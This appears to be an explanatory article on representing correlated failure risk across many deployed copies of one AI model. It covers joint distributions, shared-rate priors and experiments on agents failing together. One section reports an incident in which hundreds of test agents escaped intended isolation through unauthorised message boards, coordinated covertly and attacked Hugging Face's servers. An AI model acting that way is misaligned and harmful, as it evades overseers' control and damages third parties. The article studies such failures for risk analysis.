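# Representing correlated failure uncertainty across many deployed copies of one AI model

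## Copies of one model and the distribution of their failures

Failures are correlated when parts of a system fail together more often than they would if they failed independently. Engineers have long dealt with this in pumps, valves and flood defences. It arises in artificial intelligence because a company trains a model once and then runs many copies of it. Every copy uses the same weights (the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to an input), so they all share any flaw in those weights. Knowing how often a single copy fails is therefore not enough to tell whether failures across a deployment will occur one at a time or together. Representing that uncertainty requires a joint probability distribution over the failures of all the copies.

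### Terms, and an example of 1,000 copies

A copy is one running instance of a model. All copies have the same weights but may have different inputs, instructions and tools, as when one answers customers' e-mails while another edits software. A failure is a yes-or-no event for one copy in one time window, such as "the copy sent confidential data to an outsider between Monday and Sunday." "The copy behaved badly" is too vague because two observers could count it differently. The definition includes the time window because a 1% chance of failure per week is a much higher risk than a 1% chance per year.

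Suppose a deployment has 1,000 copies, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given week. That 1% is the per-copy failure probability, m, the probability one assigns to a particular copy's failure before observing anything. The number of copies that fail during the week, K, has a mean of 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 whether or not the failures are correlated, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means.

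The value of m determines the mean number of failures but little else about the joint distribution. That distribution assigns a probability to every pattern of failure and success across the copies, and 1,000 copies have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns. If the copies are exchangeable, meaning that relabeling them leaves the joint distribution unchanged, it is enough to give the 1,001 probabilities of K = 0, K = 1 and so on up to K = 1,000. These probabilities must sum to one and give a mean of 10, which leaves 999 degrees of freedom.

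Failures are independent if learning that some copies failed, or did not, leaves the probabilities for the rest unchanged. The usual one-number measure of departure from independence is the failure correlation, ρ, between the yes-or-no failures of two copies. It enters through the probability that both fail:

P(both fail) = m² + ρ · m(1 − m)

With m = 1%, a correlation of 0 makes this one in 10,000. A correlation of 1 makes it one in 100, so that neither copy ever fails without the other. For N copies, the variance of K is N · m(1 − m) · [1 + (N − 1)ρ], and the factor N − 1 gives even a slight correlation a large effect. In the example, a ρ of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in any single pair of copies, raises the standard deviation of K from 3.1 to 10.4. (Correlation can also be negative, but with 1,000 exchangeable copies it cannot fall below −1/999, or the variance would be less than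 zero.)

### Two distributions with the same mean

Suppose first that the 1,000 copies fail independently. K then follows a binomial distribution and is typically about 10 ± 3. A week without any failure has probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so it would happen roughly once in 440 years. Mass failure, meaning that more than half of the copies fail in the same window, is practically impossible.

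Now suppose that either the model has a flaw that makes every copy fail this week, or no copy fails. If the probability of the flaw is 1%, each copy still has a 1% chance of failing and the mean of K is still 10, but K is always either 0 or 1,000.

| | Independent failures | One flaw decides for all |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of K | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation of K | 3.1 | 99.5 |
| P(K = 0), no copy fails | 0.00004 | 0.99 |
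| P(K ≥ 1), some copy fails | 0.99996 | 0.01 |
| P(K > 500), mass failure | below 10⁻⁷⁰⁰ | 0.01 |
| P(K = 1,000), every copy fails | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ | 0.01 |

No test of a single copy in a single week could tell these two situations apart. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports an actual case of strong dependence. In one experiment, the first instance of a model handed its work to a second instance, and both failed on 90.0% of the missions where at least one failed.

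### Ignorance and chance

The 1% means something different in each column. Under independence, it resembles the frequency of an accident that keeps happening to one copy or another. In the case of the single flaw, it expresses uncertainty about whether the flaw exists, which has one answer for all the copies. Risk analysts call the first kind of uncertainty aleatory (or aleatoric) and the second epistemic. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, locate aleatory uncertainty in the structure under study, where no amount of data removes it, and epistemic uncertainty in the observer, who can reduce it by learning more. A two-layer model is one way to separate them. The outer layer represents the analyst's beliefs about unknown quantities, such as a failure rate, and the inner layer represents the randomness that remains once those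 quantities have definite values.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates the difference between chance and ignorance with a roll of a six-sided die. The roll is random, and we have also seen only three of the faces, one with a star and two blank. Based on those three, one might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. Lohn doubts that a single probability is the right tool for representing our ignorance of the hidden faces, and would add two numbers: 1/6 for the share of faces known to have a star, and 4/6 for the share that could have one.

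Two rolls of this die are dependent when its faces are hidden. Suppose each face has a one-in-three chance of a star, independently of the others. One roll then shows a star with probability 1/3. If two rolls were independent, both would show a star with probability 1/9, or 11.1%. The actual probability is 13.0%, because the hidden faces are the same for both rolls, so a star on the first is slight evidence that the die has many stars. Copies of one model correspond to the rolls, and the model corresponds to the die. Structural engineers have long made the general point. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) warned in *Aleatory or epistemic?* that epistemic uncertainty may introduce dependence among random events, and that an analyst who misclassifies the uncertainty may miss that dependence.

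### The SketchyBot argument

In a thought experiment from discussions of AI risk, running a hypothetical system called SketchyBot for one month carries a 5% chance of destroying the world. If the risk in each month is independent, running it for five years (60 months) carries a chance of 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. The same arithmetic gives about 95% for 60 copies running for a single month.

But the 5% may instead be the probability that SketchyBot destroys everything on its first day, with a 95% probability that it is harmless forever. In that case, the risk is 5% whether it runs for one month or five years, and whether there is one copy or a thousand. Surviving the first day would show that it is harmless. Someone who gives this account and the earlier one equal credence should put the five-year risk at about 50%.

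Critics pointed out that whether a risk compounds depends on whether the failures are independent. They objected to the original conclusion, that risk compounds when it comes from chance but not when it comes from ignorance, because independence does not always match that distinction. Suppose SketchyBot has a 5% chance of being misaligned, settled at random when someone first switches it on. This risk comes from chance, but it does not compound because the outcome is settled only once.

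In the opposite case, a system has excellent values but fails on 1% of all possible questions because those questions are adversarial examples (inputs that trip up a model that otherwise works). Which questions these are is already fixed, so the user's uncertainty about them comes entirely from ignorance. But if the user has no idea which questions will cause failures, learning that one was safe reveals almost nothing about the next. The chance of at least one failure therefore rises to about 63% over 100 different questions, because the user is ignorant of a separate fact about each one.

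Suppose 1,000 copies of that system each answer one question per week. If every copy gets a different question, drawn at random, the failures are close to independent and K is about 10 ± 3. If every copy gets the same question and always answers it in the same way, either all of them fail or none do. The weights and m are the same in both deployments, but in the second, every copy's result depends on the same unknown, which is whether the model fails on that question.

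The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are used inconsistently, but the choice of label doesn't change the joint distribution of failures, provided that one correctly represents what the copies share. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a blog post from the machine-learning conference ICLR, lists nine schools of thought on the two words, some of which contradict each other. Its first example is a learner that has narrowed a probability down to either exactly 0 or exactly 1, as has someone who believes that a single flaw determines whether every copy fails. The learner has as much epistemic uncertainty as possible if the term means disagreement between the remaining hypotheses, but almost none if it means the number of hypotheses left. The post adds that, for Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, the label is ultimately the modeller's choice.

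### Why uncertainty about a shared rate pushes two risks in opposite directions

Between the two extremes lies the more ordinary case of a failure rate that is the same for all copies but that nobody knows exactly. Call it the shared failure rate, p. Given p, the failures are independent, and the analyst's beliefs about p average out at m. (Averaging over those beliefs gives a mixture prior.)

The probability that two copies both fail is the average of p², written E[p²], which equals m² + Var(p) by the definition of variance. If the copies failed independently, it would be only m². Any uncertainty about p therefore raises the probability of a double failure by exactly Var(p).

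*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, calls this effect the state-of-knowledge correlation in probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs). It arises because an analyst's estimates for two valves of the same type come from the same data. In the report's example, a system has two valves side by side and fails if both fail to open. The mean failure probability of a valve is 0.0015, and squaring that mean gives about 2.3 in a million. The correct probability that both fail is the mean of the squared probability, which is 6 in a million, or 2.7 times as much. The valves do not affect each other, so the whole difference comes from the analyst's uncertainty about the failure probability they share. For simulations of such a system, the report recommends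 drawing one failure rate per trial and using it for every component of the type. It also warns that analysts routinely discard combinations of failures whose calculated frequency falls below a cutoff, so an estimate that wrongly assumes independence can remove the joint failure from the analysis.

The result holds for any number of copies, and the reason is convexity. A convex curve bends upwards, so the average of its heights at several points is at least its height at the average point. This is Jensen's inequality. The curve pⁿ, the chance that n copies all fail at rate p, is convex. So is (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that none of them fails. Therefore:

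P(all n fail) = E[pⁿ] ≥ mⁿ

P(none fails) = E[(1 − p)ⁿ] ≥ (1 − m)ⁿ

Rearranging the second line gives P(at least one fails) ≤ 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ. For a fixed mean m, uncertainty about the shared rate p raises the chance that all copies fail and lowers the chance that at least one does. When n is two or more, equality holds only if p is certain to equal m.

Suppose the weekly rate is either 0.1% or 1.9%, with even odds, so that m is still 1%. The probability that two particular copies both fail rises by a factor of 1.8, and the probability that ten particular copies all fail rises by a factor of about 300. The chance of at least one failure among the 1,000 copies falls from 99.996% to about 82%, because at the lower rate more than a third of weeks pass without a failure. Convexity determines the direction of these changes but not their size. A mass failure of 500 copies remains extremely unlikely,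 since even the higher rate produces only about 19 failures a week. It becomes a real possibility only for someone who gives weight to rates near one half or above.

### Which decisions depend on which risk

TU Delft's *System Reliability*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, divides simple systems into series systems, which fail if any component fails, and parallel systems, which fail only if all do. A ring of dikes is a series system because one breach floods the land behind it. A second ring inside the first makes a parallel system. Positive dependence between components lowers the failure probability of a series system and raises that of a parallel one.

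The same dependence can make it less likely that at least one failure occurs and more likely that failures occur together. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) examines two steps in a run of an AI security agent. With the measured dependence between them, the chance that at least one step fails is 15% lower than under independence, and the chance that both fail is 6.7 times higher. These are steps of one agent rather than copies of one model, and nobody built a redundant version that fails only if both steps fail, but the same arithmetic applies to copies.

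A deployment resembles the dike ring when a single failure does the full damage, for instance if one copy could publish instructions for a weapon. The decisions about whether to deploy and how many copies to run then depend on P(K ≥ 1), the probability that at least one copy fails. Independence is the pessimistic assumption here because it makes a failure this week almost certain, while the probability in the single-flaw case is 1%.

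If three copies of a model check every payment, and each copy fails in one week out of a hundred, a bad payment gets through only when all three fail in the same week. The weekly risk of joint failure is one in a million if the copies fail independently, but one in a hundred if a single shared flaw causes all their failures. A firm deciding whether to add a fourth copy as a checker, or to pay for a different model or a human instead, needs the probability of joint failure. Multiplying the individual failure probabilities can understate it by a factor of 10,000.

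Decisions about reserves also depend on how failures are correlated. A company with enough staff to take over from 30 failed copies will run short less than once in ten million weeks if failures are independent, but one week in a hundred if a single shared flaw makes all the copies fail together. The company can plan its average spending from the mean of 10 failures alone only if each failure costs the same to repair and a bad week is no worse than the sum of its failures.

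## What makes copies fail together, and how strongly they do

Whether three copies that check the same payments fail in the same week depends on what they have in common during that week. Let S stand for everything that two copies share, such as a flaw in the weights, a badly written instruction or a piece of news. Let q(S) be each copy's probability of failing once one knows S. If nothing else links the copies, the reasoning about an unknown failure rate carries over, with q(S) in place of p, and the failure correlation is

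ρ = Var(q(S)) / [m(1 − m)]

A shared factor therefore makes two copies fail together only if it affects their chance of failing and is uncertain or varies from week to week. If a known flaw gives every copy a steady 1% chance of failing, at random and separately for each copy, the failures are independent even though all the copies have the flaw.

### What copies have in common

All 1,000 copies have the same weights, so they share any flaw the model learned in training, such as a mistaken belief about a drug dose or a tendency to cheat on impossible tasks. Such a flaw usually needs a trigger. If the trigger is an ordinary request that every copy receives daily, all the copies fail in the same week, but if it is a rare input, only the copies that receive it fail. The worst case can be a flaw whose trigger no copy receives during testing but all of them may receive later.

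Most copies also follow written instructions from the company that deploys them, and an error in those instructions couples the failures of every copy that has them. Suppose the 1,000 copies work for ten companies, 100 for each. In any given week, each company's instructions have a 1% chance of an error that makes all of its copies fail, independently of the other companies. The mean of K is still 10, but failures now come in blocks of 100, and there is at least one such block in about 10% of weeks. Mass failure would require errors at six or more companies at once, which has a probability of about two in ten billion. (The copies are no longer exchangeable, because two copies at the same company are more closely linked than two at different companies.)

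An update can reach every copy at about the same time, so any defect it introduces can make them fail together. The update also weakens the evidence from earlier use, since a year without failures on the old version may reveal little about the new one. *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) makes a similar complaint about regulated industries, where organisations validate a system once and assume that it stays reliable, although any later update or fine-tuning (further training) may have changed it. A company can limit the damage by updating 50 copies first and waiting before it updates the other 950.

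Copies with different instructions can still fail together because of shared inputs or outside events. Many customers may ask about the same news story, or many copies may read the same corrupted database. A supplier's outage can stop every copy that relies on that supplier, whatever its weights. Replacing some of the copies with another model may not help if the shared input is difficult or misleading for both models.

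Copies can also fail together because one copy's failure causes the others to fail. Suppose each copy has a one-in-100,000 chance per week of failing by itself, and any failure spreads to all the others through a shared file. With 1,000 copies, there is about a 1% chance each week that all of them fail, and otherwise none do. The single-flaw case has the same distribution, but there the flaw decides the outcome in advance. Doubling the deployment to 2,000 copies raises the risk from spread to about 2%, because twice as many copies can start it, while the risk from the single flaw stays at 1%.

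### What makes copies behave differently

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the software that runs it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so two copies can answer the same input differently. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, with low values favouring the most probable word. Random sampling can prevent copies from failing together only on inputs that the model sometimes handles correctly. If a copy fails on a question 99.9% of the time, a second copy will almost certainly fail on it too.

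Copies with different contexts, meaning everything in their current conversations and memory, are less likely to fail together when the failure depends on what happened earlier. A copy that has spent three hours on a failing piece of software may take a shortcut that a fresh copy would not. Tools limit which failures are possible. A copy that can read files but not delete them cannot erase a customer's records, even if its weights would lead it to try. Copies with different tasks are less likely to fail together when the failure is tied to particular inputs, as in the earlier case of a model that fails on a fixed 1% of questions.

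Copies' failures are less correlated when the copies work on different tasks, but a little overlap can still matter. Suppose any two of the 1,000 copies have a 2% chance of working on the same task in a given week, and the correlation between their failures is 0.5 if they do and 0 if they don't. The overall ρ is then 0.01, which, as in the earlier calculation, more than triples the standard deviation of K.

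Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose comparing the complete configurations of agents: the model, its instructions, memory and tools, the software around it, and its history of interactions. Their experiments cover only models that answer questions without tools, so it remains unclear how much each of these components affects whether agents fail together.

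### An experiment with two agents on the same mission

The most direct evidence on copies comes from the August 2026 preprint by Bhardwaj and colleagues. They preregistered its main experiment, committing their hypotheses, sample sizes and analysis to a time-stamped repository before producing the results. The experiment consists of 18,000 missions, all small retail or financial tasks such as calculating an order's price, applying a refund policy or checking a transaction against a watchlist.

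Two AI agents work on each mission, and the first hands its output to the second. Ordinary program code then checks whether each agent broke any of its hard rules. Using code matters because an AI judge with blind spots could wrongly fail both agents for the same reason, which would make their failures look correlated when they were not.

The first agent always ran a model called mistral-small-24b. In 6,000 missions the second agent ran the same model, so the two were copies in the sense used here. Their results were as follows:

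| | Second agent failed | Second agent succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| First agent failed | 2,177 | 189 |
| First agent succeeded | 52 | 3,582 |

The first agent failed on 39.4% of missions and the second on 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%. At least one agent failed on 2,418 missions, and both failed on 90.0% of those. The correlation between their failures was 0.916.

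Bhardwaj and colleagues also give an odds ratio, which is the second agent's odds of failing when the first fails divided by its odds of failing when the first succeeds. (Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not.) Independent failures have an odds ratio of 1. When the first agent failed, the second failed 2,177 times and succeeded 189 times, so its odds of failing were about 11.5 to 1. When the first agent succeeded, the second failed 52 times and succeeded 3,582 times, so its odds of failing were about 1 to 69. The odds ratio is therefore about 790, or 784 after a standard correction that adds a half to each count to keep the ratio finite if a count is zero.

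The odds ratio is useful for comparing pairs of agents because the correlation also depends on how often each agent fails. An agent that fails more often than its partner must sometimes fail alone, so their correlation cannot reach 1. This matters for the experiment's other two conditions, each with another 6,000 missions, in which the second agent ran a different model: ministral-8b, a smaller model from the same vendor, in one condition, and gemma-3-12b-it, from a different vendor, in the other.

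| Second agent | Its failure rate | Both failed, as a share of missions where either did | Failure correlation | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 37.2% | 90.0% | 0.92 | 784 |
| Different model, same vendor | 50.8% | 73.6% | 0.75 | 131 |
| Different model and vendor | 36.9% | 79.4% | 0.82 | 107 |

The odds ratio does not clearly differ between the pair from two vendors and the pair of different models from one vendor. The correlation is higher for the two-vendor pair, but ministral-8b failed much more often than its partner, which limited that pair's correlation to at most 0.79. The odds ratio has no such limit.

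Changing the model clearly weakened the association, dividing the odds ratio by 6.0 in one case and 7.4 in the other, but a strong association remained. Even when the agents' models came from different vendors, both agents failed on nearly four-fifths of the missions where at least one failed, probably in part because some missions were hard for both models.

### Does the handoff explain the result?

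In the main experiment, the second agent worked from the first one's output, so a failure by the first could cause a failure by the second. The 90.0% therefore combines failures that spread from one copy to the other with failures caused by weaknesses the copies share. Separating the two requires agents that work on the same mission without seeing each other's output.

Bhardwaj and colleagues ran two designs without a handoff as secondary experiments. In one, two agents work in parallel and ordinary code merges their results. In the other, code checks whether at least two of three agents succeeded. Across these two designs and the handoff design, there are six comparisons of a pair of copies with a pair of different models. In all six, the copies' odds ratio is higher, by a factor of 3.4 to 8.4. The handoff cannot explain this, because the difference also appears in the two designs without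 one.

In the three-agent design, two agents ran mistral-small-24b in every condition, and only the third agent's model changed. If something other than that change had caused the results, such as a temporary problem with the provider's servers, the association between the two unchanged agents should have shifted too. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared this association across conditions in fifteen ways and found no significant difference.

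For copies that work separately, these two unchanged agents give a better estimate than the headline figure. Of the missions that at least one agent failed, both failed 83–85%, and the odds ratio was about 160 to 205. The higher odds ratio in the handoff design suggests that passing work along strengthened the association, but the designs also differ in other ways, and Bhardwaj and colleagues do not claim to separate the two causes.

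The evidence that sharing a vendor makes no difference is weaker than the evidence that sharing a model does. In all three designs, the estimated odds ratio was somewhat lower with a second vendor than with two models from the same vendor. In the parallel design this difference was statistically significant, although the share of failures that the two agents had in common did not change significantly. Bhardwaj and colleagues predicted that association would fall with each step away from a shared model, and they report that this prediction failed as a whole. But they tried only one other model from the same vendor and one from a different vendor, which is too few to show that a second vendor never helps.

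Tieman and Markou tested many more models but did not compare copies of the same model. They asked 38 models questions from ten benchmarks, five times each, and measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer. On their scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. They also measured how similar the models' writing was by compressing their answers to 100 unrelated prompts, since similar texts compress better together. Pairs with more similar writing shared more errors. Average agreement was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086, still above chance, for the least similar.

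### How far 0.916 applies to a thousand copies

In the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, both agents always worked on the same mission, so the correlation of 0.916 applies to copies with the same task. If two copies get different missions, each drawn at random, one copy's failure gives no information about the other's mission. It can only help estimate the model's overall failure rate, which is no longer very uncertain after 6,000 missions. Using 0.916 for a deployment in which every copy has its own task would greatly exaggerate the risk of mass failure.

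Another obstacle is that the agents in the experiment failed on nearly 40% of missions, against 1% a week in the running example. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds ratio stayed at 784 while each copy's failure rate fell to 1%. If one copy failed, the other would fail with a probability of about 70%, and the correlation would be about 0.7. With the odds ratios of 160 to 205 from the agents that did not communicate, both figures would be between roughly 0.45 and 0.5. These are very strong associations, but nobody has shown that the odds ratio stays the same as a model becomes more reliable.

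Another test, with a stronger first agent, shows how unstable these measures can be. Bhardwaj and colleagues had grok-4.5 hand its work to mistral-small-24b in 1,901 missions. Grok failed on 33, and the second agent failed on those 33 and another 80. Both agents failed on 29% of the missions where at least one failed, compared with 79.4% for the earlier pair from two vendors, yet the odds ratio was about 1,500. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn against comparing this odds ratio with the others. The failure rates are far lower, the models are different, and the ratio is finite only because of the correction for zero counts.

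The experiment has other limits. The work is a preprint by independent researchers, who wrote both the agents' rules and the code that scored them. The missions cover only two fields of business. The three models in the main experiment are small. They also differ in capability, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of giving the second agent a different model from the effect of giving it a better or worse one. The researchers ran all the conditions within about four hours on one day, one after another instead of mixed together. They chose the odds ratio as their main measure after seeing the data, although the measure they had registered also showed more association between copies than between models from two vendors.

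Two settings may have made the copies more alike than they would be in ordinary use. The temperature was low (0.2), so random sampling could do little to make their answers differ. Answers were also limited to 160 tokens (words or pieces of words), which left the agents little space to reason toward different conclusions.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

One can also measure dependence by running the same model on the same task many times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did this to find out whether AI models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They generally ran each model at least 30 times per question and divided its error into bias, the part that repeats from run to run, and variance, the part that changes.

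Their results include SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models repair software and automated tests check the repair. On these tests the division has a simple meaning for copies. Suppose a model fails a particular test with probability r. Its mean squared error on that test is r, because each run scores either 0 or 1. The repeated part is r², and the varying part is r(1 − r). But r² is also the probability that two separate runs both fail. Averaging over many tests therefore gives

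repeated share of error = E[r²] / E[r] = P(second run fails | first run failed)

If a model always fails the same 10% of tests, the repeated share is 100%, and a second copy will fail every test that the first one failed. If it instead fails every test in a random 10% of runs, the repeated share is only 10%, and the first copy's failure reveals nothing about the second. Both models have the same average score, so a benchmark that runs each task once cannot tell them apart. (An estimate from 30 runs comes out slightly too high, because it also compares each run with itself.)

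Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on scientific questions, software repair and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that varied between runs. This suggests that two copies given the same long task are less likely to make the same mistakes than two copies given the same short one. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy general-knowledge questions, but less consistent errors on the hardest questions, although the second trend was noisy. The tests date from the summer of 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

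The share of error that varies can be misleading on its own. Suppose a model fails 1% of easy tests, always the same ones, and 40% of hard tests, with half of that error repeated. A larger share of its error varies on the hard tests, yet two copies both fail a hard test 20% of the time and an easy one only 1% of the time. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* similarly objects that a model can have a very high share of varying error while its total error is tiny.

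Another LessWrong post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, objects that the main experiment does not settle its conclusion because it groups questions by how much reasoning the models used. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the errors could vary because of difficulty. Hägele and colleagues partly answer this by also comparing longer and shorter runs on the same question. Variation still made up a larger share of the error in the longer runs, with similar accuracy. That rules out differences in difficulty between questions, but it does not show that the extra reasoning caused the variation, since a model might reason for longer when it is already heading towards an unusual answer.

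Kinne's criticism is more relevant to dormant flaws. The method needs a correct answer to compare each run with, so it covers only the tasks for which a benchmark supplies one. Kinne worries about a model whose answers gradually move away from reality while it continues to pass its usual tests. In a deployment of 1,000 copies, all of them could have that problem at once, and no number of repeated runs on the old tests would reveal it. (Kinne founded a venture that offers a method for detecting this kind of drift, and therefore has an interest in the argument.)

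For a company that uses several copies as checkers, the split between varying and repeated errors also determines how much another copy can help. When Hägele and colleagues averaged the answers of up to 32 runs of o4-mini, the varying part of the error shrank in proportion to the number of runs, while the repeated part did not change. Adding copies therefore reduces erratic mistakes but not the errors that every copy repeats.

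### The attack on Hugging Face

These experiments involve at most a few agents at a time. In July 2026, however, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in detail how the agents communicated and which ones took part. METR, which evaluates AI systems, prepared the report with a researcher from Redwood Research and had access to the agents' messages and transcripts.

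OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found that they could leave messages in a shared software repository. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a single internal research model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

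If joining the attack counts as the failure, at most 7% of the agents failed, since 700 joined and OpenAI launched more than 10,000. But among the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined. An analyst who knew only the overall rate could not have predicted this concentration.

The agents' behaviour had several shared causes. Many of the agents on the board had the same kind of problem, because they had each been given the task of breaking into a program through a vulnerability that could not be exploited. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs have this flaw. The agents also seem to share a tendency to seek out other agents. The agent that started the main board did not know that others had set up a different one about five hours earlier. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved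 had been creating unauthorised message boards since at least May. METR also cites reports of the same behaviour in other companies' agents, so the tendency may not be specific to one set of weights.

Communication then drew in many more agents. On the board, 53 agents had posted within three hours of the first message, and 76 had within six hours. On July 11, one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and another reproduced the method and shared it. Participation among the agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% that day, as hundreds abandoned other projects. Agents working in isolation would have had little reason to switch at the same time.

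Having the same weights may also have made it easier for behaviour to spread. METR noticed that agents often seemed to understand messages too short to make sense without more background. It suggests they may already have had this background because they were instances of the same or similar models with the same or similar tasks. If so, one cannot simply add the risk from shared weights to the risk from communication, since each makes the other worse.

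Early on July 12, a large fraction of the agents on the board, including all of the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. METR could not establish why, but thinks an external process probably shut them down. An outside event can thus stop many copies at once, just as it can make them all fail.

The case does not show how many agents would have joined an attack without the message board, because METR's transcripts come almost entirely from agents that used it. There is no comparison group of agents that had the same tasks but could not communicate. Telling a shared flaw from spread between agents requires such a group, or a record of who contacted whom and when. METR also relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long, and it found errors in their work. The participation figures are therefore estimates, but an error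 of a few dozen agents would not change the overall picture.

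## Priors built from a shared, unknown failure rate

A company that is about to launch 1,000 copies needs a joint distribution for their failures before it has any record of them. Experiments with two or three agents can inform that distribution but cannot supply all of it. A common choice is a mixture prior, which averages over beliefs about the shared failure rate, p. For N copies, it has the form

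P(K = k) = E[ C(N, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ ]

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of N, and E is the average over beliefs about p. *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lecture, gives the same formula for tosses of a coin that may be biased. Nuclear risk analysts call this the "probability of frequency" model, because p is a frequency and they assign probabilities to its possible values.

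### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

Treating failures as independent given p requires only exchangeability, the judgement that relabeling the copies changes nothing. Exchangeability is weaker than independence, since the copies in the single-flaw case are exchangeable even though they always fail together.

Bruno de Finetti showed that any infinite exchangeable sequence of yes-or-no events is a mixture of independent sequences. He proved this in 1929 and extended it to other kinds of variable in 1937, according to *Online Learning in the Random Order Model* (2025). An analyst who would regard any number of copies as exchangeable must therefore assign probabilities as if all the copies shared one unknown failure rate, p. She can think of p as the share of copies that would fail if the deployment grew without limit, without believing that it is a physical property of the model. A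 prior for p is then a forecast of that share.

The theorem does not hold exactly for real deployments, which are finite. *Quantum de Finetti theorems for states and channels in any distance measure* (2026) repeats a counterexample by the statistician Persi Diaconis. Suppose exactly one of two copies will fail, and each has a 1/2 probability of failing. Swapping the copies does not change the joint probabilities, so they are exchangeable. Any mixture over p with that failure probability would make both fail with a probability of at least 1/4, but here that probability is zero.

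The same thing can happen in a large deployment. Suppose a queue contains exactly ten corrupted requests each week, these requests go to ten different copies chosen at random, and only those copies fail. K is then always 10, and the failure correlation is at its lower limit of −1/999.

A different exact result holds for a finite number of copies. *Exchangeable Bernoulli distributions* (Fontana and Semeraro, 2021) explains that every exchangeable distribution for N copies is a mixture of N + 1 simple ones. Each fixes the number of failures, K, and picks the failing copies at random, like drawing balls without replacement from an urn in which K of the N balls are red. A known rate p corresponds to drawing with replacement. The two methods give almost the same results when only a few of the balls are drawn. *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (2024) describes how Diaconis and David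 Freedman used this comparison to prove an approximate version of de Finetti's theorem. The error for k copies out of N is of order k/N, a rate that *An Information-Theoretic Proof of a Finite de Finetti Theorem* (2021) also attributes to them.

With the ten corrupted requests, the chance that ten particular copies all avoid failure is 90.40%, compared with 90.44% if the copies failed independently at 1%. This difference hardly matters for small groups of copies, but the choice between the two cases matters a great deal for the whole deployment, because K is always exactly 10 with the corrupted requests and has a standard deviation of about 3 with independent failures.

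An analyst can therefore use a mixture for all 1,000 copies if she regards them as a sample from a much larger set of exchangeable copies that the company could have launched. This is often reasonable for software, since launching another copy takes little effort. It is unreasonable if extra copies would change the behaviour of the existing ones. In the earlier example of failures that spread through a shared file, doubling the deployment raised each copy's weekly risk from about 1% to 2%. A mixture can still represent either deployment, but the analyst needs a different prior for p at each size.

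### Why the covariance equals the variance of p

Two copies both fail with probability E[p²], as shown earlier. Subtracting m², the value under independence, gives the covariance of their failures:

Covariance = E[p²] − m² = Var(p)

Dividing by m(1 − m), the variance of a single copy's yes-or-no result, gives the failure correlation, in the same form as for any other shared factor:

ρ = Var(p) / [m(1 − m)]

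The variance of p cannot be negative, so a mixture over p can represent only zero or positive correlation. The correlation is 0 if the analyst is certain of p, and 1 if p can only be 0 or 1. This restriction excludes almost nothing for 1,000 copies, but it can matter for a small group. Fontana and Semeraro give an example with three exchangeable variables, each with a probability of 1/3, whose correlation can be as low as −1/2.

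The variance of the number of failures also has a simple form:

Var(K) = N² · Var(p) + N · E[p(1 − p)]

The N² term comes from uncertainty about the shared rate p, and the N term comes from the randomness that remains once p is known. Uncertainty about p therefore accounts for most of the variance in a large enough deployment, even when Var(p) is small.

### A smooth prior for the running example

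The beta distribution is a standard choice for an unknown rate. It has two parameters, a and b, and its density is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. Its mean is a/(a + b), and its variance is m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1). Dividing that variance by m(1 − m) gives a simple formula for the correlation:

ρ = 1 / (a + b + 1)

Suppose the analyst wants m = 1% and ρ = 0.1. Then a + b must be 9, and a must be 1% of that, which gives Beta(0.09, 8.91). The variance of p is 0.0099/10, or 0.00099. For 1,000 copies,

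Var(K) = 1,000² × 0.00099 + 1,000 × (0.01 − 0.00109) = 990 + 8.9 = 998.9

The 0.00109 is E[p²], which equals m² + Var(p). The standard deviation of K is about 32 (the square root of 998.9), compared with 3.1 under independence.

For a beta prior, the probability that no copy fails is a product with one factor for each copy:

P(K = 0) = E[(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰] = (8.91/9) × (9.91/10) × … × (1,007.91/1,008) ≈ 0.65

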